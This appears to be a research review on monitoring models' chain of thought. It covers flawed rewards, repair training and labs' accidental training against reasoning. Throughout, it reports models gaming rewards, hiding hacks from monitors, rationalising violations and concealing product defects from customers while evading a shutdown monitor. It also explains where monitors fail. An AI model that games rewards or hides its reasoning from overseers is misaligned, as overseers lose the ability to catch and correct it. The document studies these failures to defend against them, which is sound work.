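*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Yan and Hewitt of Columbia University, isolates the effect of a flawed task reward. The training involves no pressure from a monitor and no penalty for mentioning anything. Yan and Hewitt trained two versions of each base model, a control with a reward that matched the instructions and another with a reward that contradicted them. Both versions received the same prompts, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by detecting a planted hint.

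They did this with three open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, three tasks and three random seeds. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the instructions and the reasoning but not the output. Its score is a version of g-mean² that allows for hacks the control model would have committed anyway:

| Task | Instruction | What the flawed reward pays for | Hack rate | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
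| Length | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Judging | Judge two responses fairly | Strongly preferring the one from Gemini | 93–100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | Passing some tests and failing others | 59–67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

A monitor that flipped a coin would score 0.25 or slightly more. The monitor here averaged 0.13 and flagged only 18% of the hacks. The control models hacked 5% of the time on average.

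On the length task, the models could reason mainly about how to stay within the word limit and then write three times that many words. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code". Because these runs rewarded mistakes, and a model that thinks less makes more of them, the shorter reasoning may have been a hack itself.

"Degrades" is a little strong, because monitorability was low throughout training. But the flawed reward did shape the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt gave traces from the length task to the untrained base models and let them write the output. Those models had exceeded the length limit in only about a tenth of their earlier responses, but with these traces they hacked 85% to 93% of the time. The traces tended to list many topics to cover. Such a list produces a long answer without mentioning the limit, so training can reinforce it as a means to the hack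 while the trace looks to a monitor like nothing more than a thorough plan.

Monitorability scores stayed low even when the reward didn't openly contradict the instructions. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, average monitorability on the length task went from 0.21 to 0.19. Anwar and colleagues also saw monitors lose accuracy when training used only an outcome reward.

OpenAI's frontier model, trained without a CoT reward, wrote out its hacks so plainly that a monitor caught 95% of them. The kind of hack probably explains much of the difference. Finding a way to make test software quit early takes some planning, which appears in the trace. The model can pick up a habit of writing too much or favouring one brand gradually, without planning it. Software could easily catch excess length by counting the words in the output, but the preference for Gemini would show up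 only across many judgements.

### Training a model to describe its reward

Yan and Hewitt propose a remedy that doesn't require the developer to know about the flaw. It has four steps:

1. During an ordinary training run, save the model's outputs on 50 spare prompts every ten steps, together with their rewards.
2. Take the five prompts whose rewards varied most and ask another language model what the reward seems to favour. It proposes eight descriptions.
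3. Put each description into the prompt of the untrained base model, and keep the one that raises its reward the most.
4. Start training again from the base model. Half the attempts at each prompt include the description, but the update treats all of them as responses to the plain prompt.

The model thereby learns to write what the description says even when it isn't given the description. Only half the attempts include the description because nearly every trace repeats it when it is present. If every attempt included it, good and bad attempts would mention the reward equally often, and training would not favour mentioning it.

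Average monitorability rose from 0.13 to 0.37, and the share of hacks flagged rose from 18% to 85%. On the coding task, one model now wrote "We need to produce buggy solution". The models hacked only slightly less often, 79% of the time compared with 87% before.

The monitor also raised false alarms on the judging task. The honest reward favoured a tie between two responses that people liked equally, and the inferred description told the model to aim for a tie regardless of quality, so the monitor flagged correctly trained models as misbehaving. On the length task, the largest model hacked only 45% of the time after the new training, and its monitorability fell slightly, from 0.23 to 0.17.

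The method requires a second training run, and it works only if the description is roughly right. A developer with an accurate description of a flawed reward might do better to fix the reward. The descriptions may be the most useful part of the work, since a developer can read them before deciding whether to train again.

### Reasoning that defends the answer

Rewarding a behaviour can also make a model's reasoning misleading to a monitor. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct towards particular behaviours, such as complying with harmful requests or always recommending the later of two payoffs. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and increasingly distorted them in its reasoning to justify the behaviour it had learned. In one trace, it concluded that writing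 a racist essay would benefit society because people would get angry and work against racism.

The monitor was the original Llama 3 8B. In a growing number of cases, it correctly flagged a violation when given only the answer but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made the same mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases. Howe and Carroll point out that developers usually choose monitors much smaller than the models they watch, to save time and money.

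For most of the tasks, the prompt asked the model to state the answer it believed correct before working through the principles, which encourages rationalisation. Without that step, the trend usually remained but was less smooth. The traces may also have been faithful. A model can mislead its monitor without hiding anything, by reasoning its way to an excuse and writing the excuse down.

### Repairing only the flaws a monitor finds

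Fixing a flawed task prevents models from exploiting the flaw, whether or not they mention the exploit in their reasoning. But developers who find flaws mainly through a monitor that reads reasoning will fix the flaws that models discuss. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes a possible "evolutionary pressure" on reasoning across several training runs.

In an invented example, a model exploits 1,000 flawed tasks, discussing the hack openly on 900 and keeping quiet about it on the other 100. Engineers use the monitor to find and repair 95% of the first group and 5% of the second. This leaves 45 openly hacked tasks and 95 quietly hacked ones, so the quiet share rises from 10% to 68%. The next model trained on these tasks will earn most of its reward for hacking on tasks where the earlier model kept quiet about it, and could learn a general habit of not discussing hacks.

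The total has also dropped from 1,000 to 140, and even the number of quietly hacked tasks is slightly lower. A veto can instead keep making quiet hacks more common.

The forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* draws a related distinction between using a detector to choose among finished models and training against it. Choosing among finished models is like asking passers-by to translate a French phrase, where the first who can do it probably speaks French. Training against the detector is like putting up a poster that offers a fortune to anyone who can say a certain sentence in French, in which case people will look it up. Repairing tasks lies somewhere between the two, because each round selects among tasks without rewarding any trace, but the next model trains on the tasks that remain.

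The effect of one round is limited by how much more often the monitor misses one kind of hack than the other. In the example, quietly hacked tasks are 19 times as likely to escape repair, so the odds shift by a factor of 19. Further rounds could shift them again. This is still conjecture; Baker and colleagues raised the possibility but had seen no sign of it. Engineers can reduce the risk by also looking for loopholes in ways that don't depend on the reasoning, such as reading the test code.

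### Ratings from people who saw the reasoning

Baker and colleagues also mention the preferences of users who read summaries of the reasoning. A user who dislikes something in a summary may give the answer a low rating, and the developer may then train a preference model on such ratings and use it as a reward. The preference model receives only outputs, but the reasoning that users saw influenced the ratings it was trained on. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes the same effect for raters who see the chain of thought itself.

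A preference model that receives only outputs can penalize reasoning only indirectly, by learning which outputs tend to accompany reasoning that people dislike and scoring those outputs lower. The lower scores could then affect the reasoning only through the same two causes as any other output penalty. The effect is probably weak where outputs reveal little about the reasoning behind them, though this is inferred from the structure of the process rather than measured. A developer can avoid the effect by collecting ratings only from people who saw neither the reasoning nor a summary of it.

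### Habits inherited from an earlier model

Developers also train models without a reward. In supervised fine-tuning on an earlier model's responses, each update makes every token of the example more likely, including the reasoning tokens. If the earlier model left its hacks out of its reasoning, the new model learns to do the same.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* raises this concern about OpenAI, which sometimes fine-tunes models on outputs from previous ones. The review calls it very plausible that inheritance and spillover each matter more than the small amount of accidental grading it assessed. If so, a developer could exclude the chain of thought from its own rewards and still pass on damage from a model trained years before. A reader of the review suggested that imitation might do harm even if the earlier reasoning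 was candid, by teaching the model that reasoning should look presentable, but wasn't sure this mattered much in practice. Without such examples, a model might base its reasoning on ordinary chat answers, which are no more candid.

Experiments so far show that one model can learn ways of reasoning from another, but they don't show that it can learn to hide its reasoning this way. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned from the traces of a 7-billion-parameter one. Afterwards, the sentences in a trace that were important according to its attention matched its teacher's more closely. The comparison covered 128 traces and was meant as a proof of concept.

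*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) examined the outputs of models trained on a reasoning teacher's responses. These models produced stereotyped content on 10.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models, but they leaked less private information. The comparison doesn't show how many of these differences came from the teacher. A direct test of inherited concealment would fine-tune two copies of one model, one on open traces and one on traces from a model that had learned to hide its hacks, and then compare a monitor's recall on each.

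Discarding examples whose reasoning a monitor flags would favour hacks that the reasoning doesn't reveal, as a veto does. But training a model to imitate examples can also teach it good habits. *Learning to Be Monitored* has a frozen copy of the model write traces using extra information that the model in training won't see. Another language model then screens the traces for unclear descriptions of what influenced the answer and for reasoning that doesn't match the answer. Small faults are fixed with local edits that don't change the answer, and the model trains on the examples that remain.

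## Rewards for reasoning that informs the monitor

Caps, divergence penalties and blind rewards are all meant to guard against the hazards of rewarding reasoning, but Anwar and colleagues, at Qualcomm and the University of Cambridge, argue that one kind of CoT reward can make reasoning more useful to a monitor. The reward goes to reasoning that helps predict the model's output, whatever that reasoning contains. A plan to tamper with the tests can receive as high a reward as a plan for a genuine fix, provided the model then does what it planned.

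### How much reasoning can tell a monitor

Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning, $O$ the output and $Y$ the property a monitor is looking for, such as whether the attempt is a hack. An ideal reader who knows the prompt has one probability for $Y$ before reading the reasoning and another afterwards. The conditional mutual information between $Y$ and $Z$ is the average size of this change, measured as a KL divergence:

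$$I(Y;Z\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(Y\mid X,Z)\,\|\,p(Y\mid X)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

It is zero if the reasoning never changes the reader's mind. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Let $\delta$ be the accuracy an ideal monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

so 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 20 percentage points. For example, suppose a model hacks in half of its attempts at a prompt, and each trace moves the ideal reader from 50% to either 60% or 40%. That comes to 0.02 nats. The reader now guesses right 60% of the time, a gain of 10 points. The bound is twice the true gain because the proof adds up the changes in both probabilities, although "hack" can gain only what "not a hack" loses. Counting the change once gives $\sqrt{I/2}$, which is 10 points here.

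The bound is most useful when the reasoning contains almost no information about hacking, because it then shows that even the best monitor can gain almost nothing from it. At 0.5 nats, the bound allows a gain of 100 points and so rules nothing out.

Some information doesn't improve a monitor's accuracy. If 10% of attempts are hacks and a suspicious trace raises the probability of a hack to 40%, the best guess is still that the attempt is honest, so accuracy stays at 90%. A developer would probably still want to look at that attempt.

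Developers often don't know in advance which property will matter, so the proposed reward uses information about the whole output. If $Y$ depends only on the prompt and the output, this information splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{I(O;Z\mid X)}_{\text{about the whole output}} = \underbrace{I(Y;Z\mid X)}_{\text{about hacking}} + \underbrace{I(O;Z\mid X,Y)}_{\text{about the rest of the output}}$$

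A trace that carries no information about the output carries none about hacking, so monitoring requires information about the output. That isn't sufficient, because all of the information may be about other parts of the output. For example, a trace could show which sorting algorithm a program will use without giving any clue to whether the model will tamper with the tests. For the same reason, even when a model can't do a task without written reasoning, a monitor won't necessarily be able to follow it.

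A real monitor does worse than the ideal one for two reasons. It may mispredict what the model will do after writing a given trace, and this error is large when the model writes in a private code. It may also predict the output correctly but misjudge whether it counts as a hack, for example by accepting a plausible excuse. Anwar and colleagues call the first error the information gap and the second elicitation error. If the two errors, measured as KL divergences, add up to $\varepsilon$, the monitor's accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of the ideal monitor's.

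Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models are poor at using private codes. If a model did learn one, the model itself would make a good monitor, since it has no information gap. Rewarding informative reasoning gives the monitor more to find, but doesn't directly reduce the information gap or elicitation error.

### Turning information into a reward

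Training needs a number for each attempt. Group-relative training already generates several attempts at each prompt, 16 in these experiments. The estimate compares how well an attempt's own reasoning predicts its output with how well the group's reasoning does on average:

$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i) - \log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)$$

Here $\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)$ is the probability that the model would write output $i$ after reasoning trace $k$. Suppose a group has four attempts, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the estimate is $\log(0.8/0.275)$, or 1.07 nats. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the estimate would be zero. The average includes the output's own trace, so the estimate can't exceed $\log G$, which is 2.77 nats for a group of 16.

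Anwar and colleagues divide the estimate by the length of the output, so that long outputs don't earn more, and then scale and cap it:

$$R_{\text{MI}} = \min(a\hat I,\ b)$$

On their coding task, $a$ was 20 and $b$ was 0.5. A 50-token program with the highest possible estimate would receive 1.1 without the cap and 0.5 with it. The cap sets only an upper limit, so the term can become a penalty when the group's reasoning predicts an output better than the output's own reasoning does. They add the term to the other rewards before computing advantages, so normalisation may still magnify it when every attempt passes.

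They also tested an oracle reward, which is +1 if the monitor's verdict on the reasoning matches the true label and −1 if it doesn't. Computing it requires reliable labels, which the mutual-information reward doesn't need.

### Training against a monitor, with and without the new term

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks with known loopholes. On the coding task, the model could write code that passed only the two tests it saw, and a hidden third test detected such code. On the mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number as correct. The problems were very hard, and the prompt included a hint that negative answers earned more reward. Another copy of the same model served as the monitor and read only the prompt and the reasoning.

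The results are averages of three runs, taken near the end of training:

| Reward | Coding: hacks | Coding: solved | Coding: monitor accuracy | Maths: hacks | Maths: solved | Maths: monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 96% | 3% | 92% | 99% | 1% | 32% |
| Outcome + monitor | 72% | 25% | 28% | 97% | 1% | 6% |
| Outcome + monitor + mutual information | 12% | 71% | 89% | 1% | 19% | 94% |
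| Outcome + monitor + oracle | 5% | 79% | 94% | 1% | 26% | 94% |
| Outcome with the loophole closed | 7% | 78% | 92% | 3% | 24% | 90% |

The mutual-information term nearly eliminated hacking on mathematics and cut it from 72% to 12% on coding, even though the model was still training against the monitor. The high monitor accuracies are less impressive, because few attempts were hacks once the term was added. A monitor that never flagged anything would be 88% accurate on coding, about the same as the real one, and 99% accurate on mathematics, more accurate than the real one.

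The low accuracies in the mathematics runs are better evidence, because nearly every attempt was a hack. With the outcome reward alone, the monitor missed about two-thirds of the hacks, although no reward depended on the reasoning. The model wrote working that looked genuine and then gave a negative answer. On a third task, translating theorems into a formal language, outcome-only training ended with a hack rate of 85% and monitor accuracy of 16%. The difficulty of the mathematics problems may have contributed to the concealment. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that training on excessively hard problems brought negligible gains in monitorability compared with training on problems of medium difficulty.

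Coding had 92% accuracy after outcome-only training, an apparent exception that may have arisen because the monitor was flagging nearly empty traces. The monitor's instructions for that task counted the lack of a detailed general solution as a sign of hacking, and a language-model judge gave these traces only 0.8 out of 4 for completeness.

The coding rewards suggest why the new term reduced hacking. The monitor's verdict was worth +1 or −1, so a hack that passed the tests without being flagged earned 2. Honest work that succeeds three-quarters of the time and is never flagged earns 1.75 on average. Adding 0.5 for informative reasoning raises that to 2.25. A concealed hack gains little from the new term if its reasoning describes a different program, so honest work can earn more than concealment. This doesn't fully explain the mathematics result, where honest work succeeded about a quarter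 of the time and $b$ was only 0.1. The model never adopted the hack in those runs, so the term may have mattered mostly early in training.

The oracle reward did slightly better, partly because it makes the total reward depend on the true label. With all three rewards combined on the coding task, a hack earns 1 whether or not the monitor catches it, while an honest failure that the monitor correctly passes earns 2, so the total reward directly discourages hacking.

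On the formal-language task, the mutual-information term reduced hacking from 98% to 26% when the model trained against the monitor, but the monitor's accuracy was still only 51%. Repeating the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model gave similar results.

The term also needed careful tuning. With a 3-billion-parameter model on the coding task, a low $b$ didn't prevent hacking, and a high $b$ led to degenerate outputs that raised the estimate without solving the problem. A reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had estimates almost a hundred times smaller, so it needed a much larger $a$.

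### Repairing reasoning after the damage

In October 2026, Bakker and Anwar turned the idea into a separate stage of training with no outcome reward, labels or monitor. The most informative quarter of the traces in each group all earn the same reward, which concentrates training on the least informative ones. The reward changes only the reasoning tokens. A separate constraint on the output tokens limits how far the model's response to a given trace can drift from the original model's. This discourages the model from giving ordinary words a private meaning.

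They applied this stage to three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways.

The first was GPT-OSS-120B after training with a length penalty. On difficult science questions, a language-model judge's combined rating of its reasoning for completeness and legibility had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction. Rewarding longer reasoning alone was competitive in this setting.

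A high rating of this kind doesn't rule out deception. In the earlier mathematics experiment, the model trained against the monitor scored 3.3 out of 4 for completeness and almost 4 for legibility, but the monitor correctly judged only 6% of the model's attempts.

The second model had learned to hide coding hacks from a monitor. The repair raised the monitor's recall from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms on honest attempts rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The share of attempts that contained hacks fell from 86% to 27%. Undetected hacks dropped from 85% to 17% of all attempts, mostly because the model hacked less. Rewarding length alone produced traces just as long, but recall reached only 3.9%. Without the constraint on outputs, recall rose to 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20% and the model solved far fewer problems.

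The third model was GPT-OSS-120B, which another team had fine-tuned on synthetic documents. These first taught it to conceal product defects from customers, then described a monitor that would shut it down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. Before the repair, the model denied defects in 56% of the cases where one existed, and the monitor caught 40% of those denials. Afterwards, it denied them in 25% of such cases, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials. Without the constraint, the denials disappeared in this test. The constraint, which is meant to preserve useful behaviour, seems to have also preserved some of the deception here.

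Reasoning can become more informative because a model describes the same behaviour more openly, or because it adopts a different plan that it both describes and follows. On the coding task, Bakker and Anwar had one version of the model write programs from the other version's traces. Most of the gain in correct code came from the new traces, since the old model also wrote correct programs when given them. The repair had changed the plans the model wrote, and its behaviour changed with them.

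They also trained models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded, including a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on three collections of harmful requests. They cut its reasoning short at various points and asked a monitor to predict whether the finished answer would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe answers, rose from 64% to 75% on one collection and by about five points on each of the others. The reasoning had become slightly shorter, so extra length can't explain the gain.

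The reasoning may also have come to influence the answer more, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among GPT-OSS-120B's traces on science questions, the share with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, but the margins of error overlapped widely.

Informative reasoning is of limited use if the model can still withhold it at will. Compression had given GPT-OSS-120B more control over its reasoning. The share of instructions about its reasoning that the model followed rose from 3% to 9%, or to 6% after adjusting for shorter traces. The repair restored some of the missing text but left this share roughly unchanged.

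### Rewarding a model for admitting an influence

*Learning to Be Monitored*, a Yale paper from the same month, has a narrower aim. It trains models to write reasoning that reveals the influence of something in the prompt, such as a suggested answer or pressure to deceive.

Measuring success is harder than it seems. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer 80% of the time when the prompt contains the suggestion and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Some of the answers in the first group would have occurred anyway, and nobody can tell which. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the two rates, the suggestion caused at least a share $R=(p_1-p_0)/p_1$ of the answers in that group, here 75%. Let $q$ be the share of those answers for which the monitor reports an influence. Its recall on the answers that the suggestion really caused, $r_c$, then satisfies

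$$\max\Bigl\{0,\ \frac{q+R-1}{R}\Bigr\} \;\le\; r_c \;\le\; \min\Bigl\{1,\ \frac{q}{R}\Bigr\}$$

If $q$ is 60%, the monitor's recall is between 47% and 80%. The upper limit assumes that as many of the monitor's reports as possible concern answers the suggestion caused, and the lower limit assumes that as few as possible do. The sensitivity measure Guan and colleagues use for such tests equals the upper limit, so it can overstate recall.

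The Yale researchers compared three ways of training. One trained the model to imitate screened traces written by a frozen copy of it that had extra information. In another, the model wrote its own traces while a frozen copy with extra information guided it token by token. This second method excluded the output tokens from the training objective.

The third was reinforcement learning with two graders. One checked whether the output showed the targeted behaviour, and the other checked whether the reasoning attributed that behaviour to the prompt. The model received +4 if both answers were yes, −2 if the answers differed and 0 if both were no.

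The researchers tested each method on three models with 4 to 24 billion parameters, using three monitors. They calculated an upper and a lower score by multiplying the upper and lower limits on recall by the share of attempts without the targeted behaviour that the monitor left unflagged. The upper score rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, and the lower score rose in 26. The gains varied widely. Under one monitor, reinforcement learning raised a Mistral model's upper score from 46 to 76 out of 100 and its lower score from 37 to 62, while another combination gained 0.01 points.

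In one test, a model had to advertise a privacy app that secretly collected user data. The prompt warned that downloads would fall if the model didn't promote privacy. The original model wrote that it must refuse to deceive people, then advertised privacy anyway. After each kind of training, the model still advertised privacy, but its reasoning cited the pressure for downloads.

That example also shows a weakness of the third method. A model that openly decides to deceive and then does so earns +4, while one that stays honest earns 0. The reward makes deception easier to detect but also encourages it. A developer would need to either add a stronger reward for honesty or limit this training to harmless influences.

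### Earning the reward without informing anyone

The simplest way for a model to make its output predictable is to write it in the reasoning first. Anwar and colleagues found little sign that this explained their results. On the formal-language task, 53% of traces contained the complete output, but removing the copied text hardly changed the monitor's accuracy. Many of the copies were drafts, which the model sometimes revised. Bakker and Anwar also found that their gains remained after they removed copied answers.

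A model that knows how the reward works may behave differently. Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that the grader favoured reasoning that made its answer predictable. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%, and the estimate rose by about a quarter. They don't regard the increase as meaningful, and their judge found explicit attempts to game the grader in only about 1% of traces. They also note that copying earns no reward if the other traces in the group predict the same answer. A copy of a hacked program would be useful to a monitor that reads only the reasoning, but would add nothing for one that also reads the output.

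A private code is a more serious problem because the model itself calculates how predictable its output is. Anwar and colleagues tested this by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while convincing a monitor that it would get them wrong. Without the mutual-information term, the model left out steps and solved about 60% of the equations. With the term, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor in one of five runs and wrote complete reasoning. In three runs, it partly fooled the monitor, sometimes by writing mistakes that it then ignored. In the last run, it wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow and failed at the equations, yet this run had by far the highest mutual-information estimate.

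That failure is reassuring about small models, but the reward still favored the wrong thing. Anwar and colleagues suggest that another model could calculate the probabilities instead, since it couldn't use a code it can't read to predict the output. They haven't tested this. Bakker and Anwar's constraint on outputs also discourages new codes, but they don't present it as a guarantee.

The estimate also compares only attempts at the same prompt. If a model hacks in exactly the same way every time, its output is equally likely after every trace in the group, so admitting the hack earns no extra reward. An ideal monitor could predict the hack from the prompt alone, but a real monitor might not.

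*Learning to Be Monitored* objects that the reward can encourage information unrelated to the property being monitored. Anwar and colleagues partly answer this objection by proving that if training adds information to the reasoning without removing any, no property of the output becomes harder for an ideal monitor to predict, and at least one becomes easier. But they acknowledge that training may also remove information, and that the property that becomes easier to predict may not be the one that matters. The Yale methods target the relevant influence directly, but the researchers didn't test them on other kinds of misbehaviour or on models instructed to evade monitoring.

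All of these rewards still depend on the reasoning. Bakker and Anwar reply that their method involves no monitor and therefore avoids "training against the monitor". Their method does differ from a veto, because the model can earn the full reward while writing openly about a hack, and the training doesn't single out any monitor to evade. But the model can still exploit flaws in the estimate, as it can exploit flaws in any other reward. Bakker and Anwar recommend using their stage alongside the practice of protecting reasoning from direct pressure.

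No one knows how long the gains would last. Bakker and Anwar want tests of whether the gains survive further training and deliberate attempts at evasion. A more capable model could learn to write informative reasoning that it doesn't need for the task, but later training that rewards only outcomes would do little to preserve that reasoning.

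## Testing whether a reward has depended on the reasoning

A developer that limits rewards on reasoning still has to check that its training code followed the limit. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that it had accidentally given a reward access to a model's chain of thought. Several tests can detect such a fault after training, but they differ in sensitivity, and a fault too small to detect may still matter in a very large training run.

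### The accidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a technical error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and in some cases preference models did too. The error occurred in tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, in office work, and in a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

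Anthropic had made similar mistakes before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate error in Opus 4.6's training that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that training the older Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had put some pressure on their reasoning, which probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information there. The company had no strict policy against such pressure, but moved away from it with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

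In August 2026 Anthropic published new estimates, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The reasoning had leaked into the reward in 0.2% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% from April, possibly because the new estimates count only episodes that Anthropic trained on. Anthropic said it had previously believed it had removed almost every source of leakage, but then found more. thezvi therefore treats the new figures as lower bounds.

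OpenAI found its mistake by scanning past runs with a system it built to detect training on the chain of thought. Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of OpenAI's analysis, reports that language-model graders could read the reasoning during part of the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Redwood had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, so even attentive outsiders can't easily tell from a model's behaviour whether it happened.

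In Google's small accidental run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the reasoning, so the model could lose reward for writing about a shortcut. Cheng quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, solution features associated with reward hacking rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

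If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, those percentages mean that for every 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 of them silent, there were 1,260 at the end, 459 of them silent. Silent hacks would have quadrupled while hacks the model mentioned fell from 888 to 801, so all of the growth would have been in silent hacks. The model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end of the run.

### Reading what the grader received

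The most direct test is to look at what the grader received and check whether the reasoning is there. Redwood Research thinks that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have caught the 8% fault. If a fault affects a share $f$ of attempts, the chance that $n$ random samples all miss it is

$$(1-f)^n$$

The size of the fault makes an enormous difference:

| Share of attempts affected | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
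|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview, April estimate) | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 22% | 199 |
| 0.2% (Opus 4.6, August estimate) | 82% | about 1,500 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 99% | about 30,000 |

An auditor who knew the reasoning wasn't supposed to be there would almost certainly find the 8% fault. Redwood suspects that some of Anthropic's staff may not have known this.

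Redwood guesses that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a process for catching most faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It admits to speculating wildly about what happened inside Anthropic. If the August estimate for Opus 4.6 is right, the first guess is too optimistic for that model, because 100 random samples would probably have contained no leaked reasoning.

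Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find this kind of fault, which usually sits in the code of a particular training environment and may affect every attempt made there. If it does, one sample from each environment would reveal it, even where the environment contributes few attempts to the run. Redwood guesses that the fault arose because many groups were probably writing environments in parallel, any of them could expose the reasoning, and nobody was responsible for making sure that none did. This also supports checking each environment. Redwood suggests looking harder at the most influential parts of training as well, such as the end, where the earlier Opus 4.6 error was concentrated.

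An audit of past samples comes too late for the model that produced them. Before a developer has trained any production model on a new set of environments, it may not have a representative sample to audit, so a check at that stage has to test the reward code itself.

### Changing the reasoning and grading again

If a reward depends only on the prompt and the output, changing the reasoning can't change the score. Redwood Research proposes a test based on this. The developer samples finished attempts, alters the chain of thought in each while leaving everything else alone, and runs the reward function again. In symbols, the test checks whether

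$$R(x,z,o) = R(x,z',o)$$

where $z'$ is the altered reasoning. Software can do this for thousands of attempts without anyone reading them.

When the reward comes from ordinary code, such as unit tests with fixed results, any change in the score after altering the reasoning proves that the reward depends on the reasoning. A language-model grader is harder to test because it may give the same attempt different scores. The developer therefore also has to grade the unaltered attempt twice and check whether altering the reasoning changes the score by more than regrading does.

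Suppose a grader uses a ten-point scale, and its repeated scores for one attempt vary with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and averaging over $n$ pairs divides this by $\sqrt{n}$. Detecting an average shift of 0.1 points at two standard errors therefore takes about 800 pairs, and detecting a shift of 0.01 points takes about 80,000.

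Swapping one bland trace for another would not detect a grader that reacts only to admissions of hacking, however many pairs the developer tests. A better test adds an admission to a clean trace, removes one from a trace that contains it, and checks whether the reward changes. The developer has to think of the right admissions in advance, which is easy for known hacks and hard for attitudes that nobody has yet seen the model express.

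A simpler test can show whether the grader had access to the reasoning at all. The developer plants a random string in the reasoning and searches the grader's input for it. This detects access even if the grader ignores the reasoning, so it can't measure how much harm the access did.

### Comparing graders with and without the reasoning

To measure how much its exposed graders had relied on the reasoning, OpenAI compared the verdicts of a CoT-aware grader, which could read the reasoning, with those of a CoT-blind grader, which couldn't. A language model's verdict can change with the wording of its instructions, so OpenAI also compared two CoT-blind graders with slightly different prompts as a baseline. According to Redwood Research, the aware and blind graders agreed about as often as the two blind ones did.

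This rules out a large effect, but Redwood points out that the comparison isn't very sensitive. The two blind graders might disagree 3% of the time. If reading the reasoning independently reversed another 1% of verdicts, the disagreement between aware and blind graders would be about 3.9%. Grading more attempts would measure both rates more precisely, but wouldn't show whether the reasoning caused the difference, because the 3% depends on which two prompts OpenAI compared. Blind graders using another pair of prompts might disagree 2% or 4% of the time.

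Redwood asked instead for the average difference between the rewards from graders that see the reasoning and graders that don't, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training. This measure would average over several prompts for each type of grader and estimate how much of the reward the reasoning explains.

Even that number can miss a dependence concentrated on one kind of sentence. In the toy model of OpenAI's original experiment, where each kind of attempt grows in proportion to an exponential of its reward, let $p$ be the share of traces that mention a misaligned goal. Let $D$ be the aware grader's score minus the blind grader's score for the same attempt. The part of the change in $p$ that comes from reading the reasoning is

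$$p(1-p)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[D \mid \text{goal mentioned}] - \mathbb{E}[D \mid \text{goal not mentioned}]\bigr)$$

per unit of training. Suppose the model mentions such a goal in 0.1% of traces. One aware grader reverses 0.1% of verdicts at random, which makes the term in brackets zero. Another marks down every trace that mentions the goal and changes nothing else. Each agrees with the blind grader 99.9% of the time, but only the one that marks down the goal teaches the model to stop mentioning it. A developer worried about a particular kind of admission therefore needs to compare the graders on traces that contain it, and may have to write those traces specially.

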